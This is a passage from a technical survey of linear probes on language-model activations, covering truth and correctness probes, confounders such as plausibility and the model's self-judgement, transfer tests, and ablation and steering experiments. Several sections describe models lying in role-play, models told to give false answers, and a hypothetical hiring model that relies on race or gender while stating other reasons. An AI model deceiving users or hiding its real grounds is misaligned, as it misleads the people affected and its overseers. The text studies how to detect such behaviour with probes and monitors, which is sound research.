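A probe trained to detect truth might instead detect how plausible the text is. For statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes for plausibility on text that states no facts and ends in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes predicted truth well for statements about Spanish translations, where plausible statements are nearly always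 true, but did worse than chance on some datasets where plausibility and truth are negatively correlated. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred better, so they must have detected something besides plausibility.

The probes transferred even better when the training data included opposites. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, which have nothing to do with the sizes of numbers. But all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the probes could be tracking what people commonly believe rather than what is true.

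Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why opposites help. They approximated the activations of a statement on topic i as

φ ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

where μᵢ is the topic's average, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The product τp is the property from the section on label-free methods that is 1 whenever a statement would be true without the "not". In effect, t_P represents whether, say, Paris and France belong together.

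If the training data contains only affirmative statements, the mass-mean direction is 2(t_G + t_P), because an affirmative statement is true exactly when the things it mentions belong together. Negation reverses this relationship, so the formula above applies to negated statements. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the t_P terms cancel, leaving 2t_G. Bürger and colleagues built a probe from t_G and a direction for polarity, and compared it with logistic regression and contrast-consistent search in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. All three methods were trained on both kinds of statement.

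| Test | Probe using t_G | Logistic regression | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics absent from training | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

A new grammatical form was evidently a harder test than a new topic. The role-play result is striking because the facts came from the prompt. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about bugs. But this test had only 104 clear-cut replies, so the error bound quoted earlier gives a margin of 13 percentage points.

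### From statements to questions

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes in eight Llama models on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard because 0.5 is chance level.

| Models | Topics with AUROC above 0.5, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with and without chat training | 0 |
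| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without chat training | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. The formula suggests a weaker conclusion, because an AUROC above 0.5 means roughly that t_G is longer than t_P. A failure therefore shows that belonging together outweighs truth in that model, but t_G may still be there. Bürger and colleagues did find t_G in LLaMA2-13B-chat by training on both kinds of statement.

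With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on simple statements also did better than chance on statements with "and" and "or", on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and on trivia. They generally ranked answers to the exam questions better than probes trained on those questions did. Putting wrong answers among the worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter the model's own answers to trivia questions. Of these answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were correct. These figures imply that only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, so the probe was usually right to reject an answer. However, more than a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

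### One truth feature or many

Partial transfer of this kind has two competing explanations. The first is that the network has no single truth feature, only separate features for correct geography, translations and sums, and a probe finds whichever ones its training data cover. Probes should then work well within each task, but adding more tasks to the training data shouldn't help much with an unfamiliar one. The second is that a shared truth feature exists, but a probe trained on a narrow dataset also picks up features that correlate with truth only in that dataset. More varied training data should then help on new tasks, even if the number of examples stays the same.

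Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the second prediction in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. A logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that dataset and 54% on eight others. Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA gave similar accuracies, 80% on TruthfulQA and 57% on the others, so the drop can't be mainly due to the limits of linear probes. Probes trained on more than 40 datasets reached about 70% on kinds of task they had not seen, even with an average of ten examples per dataset.

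This favours a shared feature, but a probe could instead have learned to recognise machine-written answers. For many of the datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 generated the wrong answers while the right answers came from the original data, and this confounder would carry over from task to task.

There is also evidence for the first explanation. Lu, whose experiments are described below, cites several studies in which truth directions vary. Azizian and colleagues (2025) describe them as orthogonal across tasks, and Schouten and colleagues (2025) as sensitive to context. Ying and colleagues (2026) propose a continuum from broadly shared directions to domain-specific ones. Bürger and colleagues' results also fit the first explanation, since they could still read the truth of statements about cities after removing both t_G and t_P.

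But orthogonal directions are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose every task shares the truth direction a and adds its own confounder, which is three times as long as a and orthogonal to both a and the other confounders. The mass-mean directions for two tasks then have a cosine of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, although both contain a. Averaging over 40 such tasks largely cancels the confounders, and the resulting direction has a cosine of 0.9 with a. Comparing two narrow probes therefore can't settle whether the tasks share a truth direction. A better test is whether a probe trained on many tasks works on a new one, and on that test the 70% result lies between the two predictions.

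### Uncertainty probes under increasing shift

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly probes' performance falls as the test data become less like the training data. They trained over 2,000 probes, each on the same amount of data, to predict how reliable a model's answers are. To score a probe, they ranked the answers by the probe's uncertainty and measured how well the remaining answers improved as the most uncertain were discarded. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0. The results below are for the most robust of the established probes overall, a small neural network that reads a middle layer of the model.

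| Training data | Short answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Short answers, Gemma-2-9B | Long answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Long answers, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Other datasets, from the same and other tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
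| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (probability of the answer) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

For short answers, a probe trained on several datasets from a different task did better than one trained on a single dataset from the same task, which again suggests that variety matters. But the probability that the model gave to its own answer, which needs no training, beat the probe trained on several datasets in every row of the table except one. For long answers, nothing transferred well.

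Linear probes fitted separately to each dataset still worked. Stacey and colleagues infer that the information about correctness remains under shift, but its relation to the activations changes. Both explanations of partial transfer are consistent with this.

Some choices in designing a probe made little difference on familiar data but a large difference elsewhere. A probe that read only the last token of the answer scored 0.57 on familiar data, compared with 0.58 for one that averaged all the answer's tokens. On a different task, the scores were 0.09 and 0.25. Tuning the probe on familiar data alone would not have revealed this advantage of averaging.

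### Correctness or the model's own judgement

A probe that transfers well may still be tracking something other than truth. A model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones, so its own judgement is a confounder for correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated correctness from self-judgement in four models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

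Lu sampled eight answers to each of many maths problems and questions about film actors, and kept one right and one wrong answer where both occurred. Lu then asked the same model whether it believed each answer was correct, and discarded pairs where it was unsure about either one. The activations came from the end of the answer, before that question. The informative cases were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A correctness probe should rank the correct answers higher.

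Lu trained mass-mean probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other, then swapped the subjects. In all eight tests, two for each of the four models, the probes instead ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.87. By the formula for disagreeing properties, the direction for the model's judgement must therefore be longer than the direction for correctness.

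Lu also tried to isolate the directions for correctness and judgement. For correctness, Lu took the difference between correct and wrong answers among the endorsed answers, did the same among the rejected answers, and averaged the two differences. On the conflicting cases in the other subject, this direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44, while the corresponding direction for judgement scored between 0.57 and 0.93. Both patterns also held on MMLU and TruthfulQA.

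A direction unrelated to correctness would score about 0.5, so scores this far below it need an explanation. Lu's model of the activations has the same form as the one at the start of this section, with a for correctness and b for judgement, plus an interaction that cancels here. The isolated correctness direction is then 2a, and the averages of the two kinds of conflicting answers differ by 2(a − b). The dot product of these two vectors is 4(‖a‖² − a·b), which is negative if a and b overlap enough that a·b exceeds ‖a‖². The reversed ranking may therefore come from this overlap, and the activations could still hold separate information about correctness. A probe fitted directly to conflicting answers might find it. Lu tested only these simple contrasts, on cases selected for confident disagreement, so the results don't show how often ordinary answers would mislead a probe.

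This suggests another reading of the evidence for a shared truth feature, in which the feature represents the model's judgement of what is true. A probe for that judgement suits the estate agent example, because a lie contradicts what the model represents as true. But it would miss errors that the model confidently represents as true, which users most need help with.

### When the answer already shows as much

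In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared probes with a model's own output. They asked Qwen3 models 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model answered "yes" every time. A probe still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on logical structures absent from its training data.

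The margin between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions nearly as well as the probe did, so the probe's success does not show that the model has hidden knowledge.

| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when restricted to "yes" or "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

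In the smallest model, the margin favoured "yes" on every question, but less strongly when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the threshold for "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. Where a probe only slightly outperforms the margin, as in the larger models, there is little reason to say that the model contains information its outputs don't reflect.

Some of the probe's success also had nothing to do with logic. With the premises removed from the input, a probe still reached 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions were implausible by themselves. When the change only swapped roles, so that both versions used the same words, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. These cases are much better evidence that the activations encode whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

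The results were different when the models had to write their own conclusions. In the 4-billion-weight model, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which a reader can see without looking at the activations.

### Centroids as a proposed remedy

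One proposal is to change what the probe reads. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), the probe reads centroids instead of activations. For a component f of the network, such as one layer, the centroid at an input is

μ(x) = Jᵀ1,

where J is the table of derivatives of f's outputs with respect to its inputs, and 1 is a list of ones. It is the gradient of the sum of the outputs, so it describes how the component responds to small changes near x. The hope is that a property the component ignores will leave no trace in this response.

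Walker and colleagues coloured pictures of clothing, varying how strongly the colour correlated with the type of clothing. Probes on the activations could detect the colour even when it was random and so useless for the task, while probes on the centroids could detect it only to the extent that it helped to identify the clothing. This property is useful, but it doesn't remove the confounders that matter most here, because a colour that correlates with the clothing in training helps the network and is kept in the centroids.

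The test on truth is harder to interpret. Walker and colleagues fitted mass-mean probes to Marks and Tegmark's plausibility data, using one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and applied them to true and false statements. The centroid probes transferred better than the activation probes, but this is not clearly a success. The training labels recorded plausibility, so a probe that tracked plausibility should do badly wherever plausible statements are false. A fairer test would train probes on truth and check whether the centroid probes avoid tracking plausibility.

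Centroids can also miss a concept that the network uses. If a component is linear, J is the same for every input, so the centroid is constant and a probe can't read anything from it, even if the component passes the concept on intact.

### Designing a transfer test

The most informative test inputs are those for which the concept and a suspected confounder predict different labels. For a truth probe, these include negated statements, implausible truths, and wrong answers that the model rates as correct. Results on these inputs need to be reported separately, because if they make up 5% of the test set, a probe that gets all of them wrong can still score 95%. Adding them to the training data is a good way to improve a probe, but the test then needs to use a different confounder.

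Testing a probe on new domains can reveal confounders that nobody suspected. Stacey and colleagues recommend testing both a small shift, where one dataset is left out of a varied training set, and a large one, where the probe is trained on a different task. The layer and tokens should also be chosen using data from outside the target domain. The test should also reflect whether the threshold has to transfer. A constant shift in the scores doesn't change AUROC, and Bürger and colleagues centred each dataset on its own average in some of their analyses. A monitor that classifies one statement at a time can't centre its data this way, so its test should use a threshold fixed beforehand.

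Finally, the probe needs a baseline that uses only the text and is trained and transferred in the same way. For a model's own answers, the output probabilities are a second baseline, often hard to beat. In Stacey and colleagues' survey of earlier work, 46% of the papers had no strong untrained baseline, and 54% tested only one type of shift. The labels need checking too. Villuri and colleagues marked generated answers as correct by matching keywords, so the labels depended on the wording. Probes appeared to predict correctness and transferred to new logical structures, but the ten text features did slightly better.

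## Whether the model uses the feature that matches the concept

A probe could track a concept on every new kind of input even if the information it reads never affects the network's output. People disagree about whether such a network represents the concept. On informational theories of representation, it does, because its activations carry information about the concept, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that these theories make probes directly relevant to what a language model represents. McGrath and colleagues made a similar working assumption about AlphaZero, treating a concept as represented when a weighted sum of a layer's activations predicts it.

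Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets a stricter standard. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this ties every representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. This is a real drawback, but without some requirement of use, the networks with random weights described earlier would count as representing a great many concepts.

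Part of this dispute is about how to use a word. Whether a feature affects the output is a separate question, and researchers can't settle it with probe scores. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. An accurate probe is evidence that refusal can be decoded from a layer. To claim that the layer affects refusals, researchers have to change its activations and check whether the refusals change.

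### Removing a direction and changing its value

Let v be a concept direction scaled to length 1, so that v·φ is how far the activations φ extend along it. One kind of intervention, called ablation, projects the direction out:

φ′ = φ − (v·φ)v.

Afterwards v·φ′ is 0 for every input, so a probe along v gives the same output for all of them. Computing φ − PPᵀφ removes several directions at once, where the columns of the matrix P are those directions, at right angles to each other and with length 1.

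The other kind changes the value along v instead of erasing it. Researchers either add a multiple of v or swap in the value from another input:

φ′ = φ_base + (v·φ_source − v·φ_base)v.

The TCAV sensitivity score from the section on labelled probes predicts the effect of a very small addition of this kind.

In the toy layer, projecting out the truth direction changes the activations of "A whale is a mammal" from (2, 0) to (1, −1), the same as those of "A whale is a fish". As in the TCAV example, this affects the output if a later layer computes the sum of the two neurons but not if it computes their difference, even though a truth probe is perfectly accurate in both cases.

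### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied removal to BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier for a grammatical property, projected out the directions it used, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

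These results are for BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
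| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can read but the task doesn't need, since removing them even helped slightly. But coarse parts of speech clearly mattered. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" after the removal.

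Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with importance to the task, with a rank correlation of 0.085. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only six properties and ignores how easy each one is to guess. If we instead rank the properties by how much the probe improves on always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the drop in word prediction is 0.77. Neither correlation is statistically significant. The drops are also hard to compare, since removing 738 of 768 directions would damage almost any task.

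A finding that a feature is unused applies only to the layers tested. With the words hidden, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did reduce accuracy. Projection also removes only what a linear classifier can find. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers could still identify the parts of speech to within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy.

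### When the probe picks an unused direction

An intervention can also fail because the probe chose a poor direction for a concept that the network does use. Emneby and colleagues explain how this happens. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions of variation, a probe with a ridge penalty λ and n training examples gives each direction the weight

w = covariance with the concept / (variance + λ/n).

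Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the concept, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction in which the activations barely vary. With a penalty of λ/n = 0.1, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the direction that a probe finds for people's birth years. They swapped two people's values along that direction and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to the other person's. With an unpenalized probe, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained specifically to make the swaps work reduced it to 6.4. The ridge direction was 26 degrees from that trained direction, while the unpenalized one was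 85 degrees away.

In Llama, the bad probe could be identified by its error on held-out data, but this didn't work in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. In the small transformer, the unpenalized probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet steering with the unpenalized probe did almost nothing. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by how well the resulting probe works in interventions.

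In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues, a direction that does affect behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false answers about factual statements, then ranked sparse autoencoder features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

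The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Some gap was likely from the start, because they had selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. In one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the features represent truth, but features that merely favour the word "True" would produce the same pattern.

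### Plans in Sokoban

The strongest positive case comes from Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model for looking ahead. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 activations per square, and runs three rounds of computation before every move.

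They defined two concepts for each square of the board:

- The agent's approach is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- The box push is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

These values depend on what this particular agent does later, so the board alone doesn't determine them. Bush and colleagues therefore let the agent finish each game before labelling its earlier positions. They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 more. Because "never" is by far the most common label, they scored the probes by F1 averaged over the five labels.

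The probes on the agent's activations far outperformed probes on the board itself at every layer. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the agent stores each square's value at that square. We would expect any agent to represent the move it is about to make, so the squares it reaches much later are more informative. The directions decoded at those later squares usually formed paths from boxes to targets.

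Those paths grew over the rounds of computation. In the published examples, they extended forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. Sometimes a longer route replaced a short but blocked one. Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds. Over those rounds, the probes predicted the agent's later actions more and more accurately, as one would expect if the agent were refining a plan.

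To test whether the agent acts on these plans, they built levels that can be solved by a short route, which the agent normally takes, or a long one. They added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

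| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The same, with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar length often worked too, so some of the effect probably comes from disturbing the short route in any way. The 200 levels of each type were also made by rotating and reflecting only 25 distinct ones. But the advantage over random vectors is large, especially for boxes in the last layer, and an agent with badly damaged activations would be unlikely to finish the puzzle. The two concepts also became easier to decode at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

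### Tracing what produces a probe's score

Interventions on a direction don't explain how the network computes the value along it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) adapts circuit tracing, which normally follows the contributions of sparse features to the score of the next token, to follow their contributions to a probe's score w·φ. Circuit tracing replaces the main nonlinear part of each layer with a sparse approximation, so that most contributions can be added up along linear paths. The result is a graph of the features that made the concept detectable in a particular prompt.

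Such graphs can expose a confounder. In Gemma-2-2B, much of a toxicity probe's score came from two features in the first layer, one for insults about intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. The most informative feature for a sentiment probe was active in 87 of 100 prompts, almost equally for positive and negative ones, so it probably detects that the text is a film review.

Palit and colleagues then removed features that appeared only in the probe's graph or only in the next token's graph:

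| Features removed | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next token changed | Truth score (41.9 before) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The researchers conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separable mechanisms. The top two rows don't establish that, because the researchers had already excluded every feature the two graphs share. If the model used the concept to choose the next token, the features involved would be among the shared ones, and removing those changed both the score and the token. The concept could also affect later tokens without affecting the next one. The method seems more useful for finding what a probe responds to than for showing that the model doesn't use the concept.

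### Four claims about arithmetic

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tests four claims separately: that a concept is decodable, that its values form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to this concept and not a related one, and that the output depends on it. The paper studies two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, with 108 concepts such as carries and digits of the answer. Each test applies to one "cell", the paper's term for a combination of model, layer, concept and way of preprocessing the activations.

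| Claim | Test | Cells that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Average activations differ between the concept's values by more than chance | 1,445 of 1,620, without preprocessing |
| Shape | One named shape fits clearly better than a smooth trend and the other shapes | 338 of 1,457 |
| Ownership | The shape's advantage over a smooth trend grows when the directions of related concepts are removed | 253 of 1,330 |
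| Causal use | Removing the shape's directions changes the answer's score by at least 0.5 more than removing random directions | about 42% of 1,330 |
| All four | A slightly looser test of shape, and the other three as above | 46 of 1,330 |

Nearly all the winning shapes were ribbons (helices whose radius changes with the value) or tori. The score in the causal test is the one the model converts into a token's probability. Raising it by 0.5 multiplies the token's odds by about 1.65, and lowering it by 0.5 divides them by the same factor.

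The ownership test is the most questionable of the four. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21. The average activations for answers ending in 1 are therefore a weighted average of the average activations for products such as 21 and 81. Removing the directions for the products also removes the directions for the digit, even if the network went on to compute the digit. None of the 217 cells for answer digits and carries passed, and Kumar and colleagues say this is the expected result for the last digit. So failing the test is poor evidence that the network doesn't represent such a concept.

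Removing the shape's directions also affected the answer about equally often in cells that passed the ownership test (41%) and cells that failed it (42%). An effect on the output can therefore show that the network uses certain directions, but not which of several related concepts it uses them for.

### How interventions can mislead

An intervention may create activations that no input would produce. If we set truth in the toy layer to its average value instead of removing it, "A whale is a mammal" gets the activations (1.5, −0.5), which none of the four sentences produces on its own. A real network's response to such values may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

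Swapping in a value from a real input reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that interventions can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a neuron u carries the concept but has no effect on the output, while a neuron t would affect the output but is 0 on every real input. Let v = (1, 1)/√2 be the direction that mixes them equally. Swapping along v from an input with u = 0 to one with u = 1 sets both neurons to ½. The output changes because t is no longer 0, although neither neuron carries the concept to the output on real inputs. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their own control, a comparison with random directions, wouldn't reveal this problem.

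A direction trained to make swaps succeed could be this kind of mixture. A ridge probe would give t no weight, because t never varies. The two methods found fairly similar directions for birth year, which is therefore reassuring.

Interventions can also miss a concept that the network uses. If two neurons both represent the concept and either one is enough to produce the output, removing just one doesn't change the output. To show that a network needs a concept, researchers would have to remove every copy at once.

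Some concepts can't be changed separately in the input. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen, which stands between its own king and an attacking piece. Moving the queen off the line would make it safe from that piece, but would also put the king in check and change many other concepts. We could instead change only the activations that encode the threat to the queen. That would test whether the network uses them, but it might also produce a combination of concepts that no chess position has, and incoherent results in later layers.

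### When use matters

Monitoring needs only a feature that correlates with the concept on the inputs being monitored. Palit and colleagues describe a harassment report that quotes an insult, after which the model might predict a harmless next word, "removed". A content monitor should flag the insult whether or not the insult influences that prediction. Decodability is also enough to compare stages of training.

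Whether a model uses a feature matters when the aim is to explain or change what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a model that interviews job applicants and may rely on race or gender while giving other reasons for its recommendations. A probe that reads an applicant's gender from the activations doesn't show that the model discriminates. A change in the recommendations when researchers altered that feature and left the rest of the application alone would be much stronger evidence. If the recommendations stayed the same, the model might still be relying on another copy of the information.

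Herrmann and Levinstein also call a feature a belief only if the model uses it and it is accurate, coherent and consistent across subjects. The effect of a grammatical feature is easy to predict. Changing the feature for "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are" as the next word. Truth is harder to test because an honest model and a deceptive one would both need it, but for different outputs. They suggest testing the model's practical advice. If researchers push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain.
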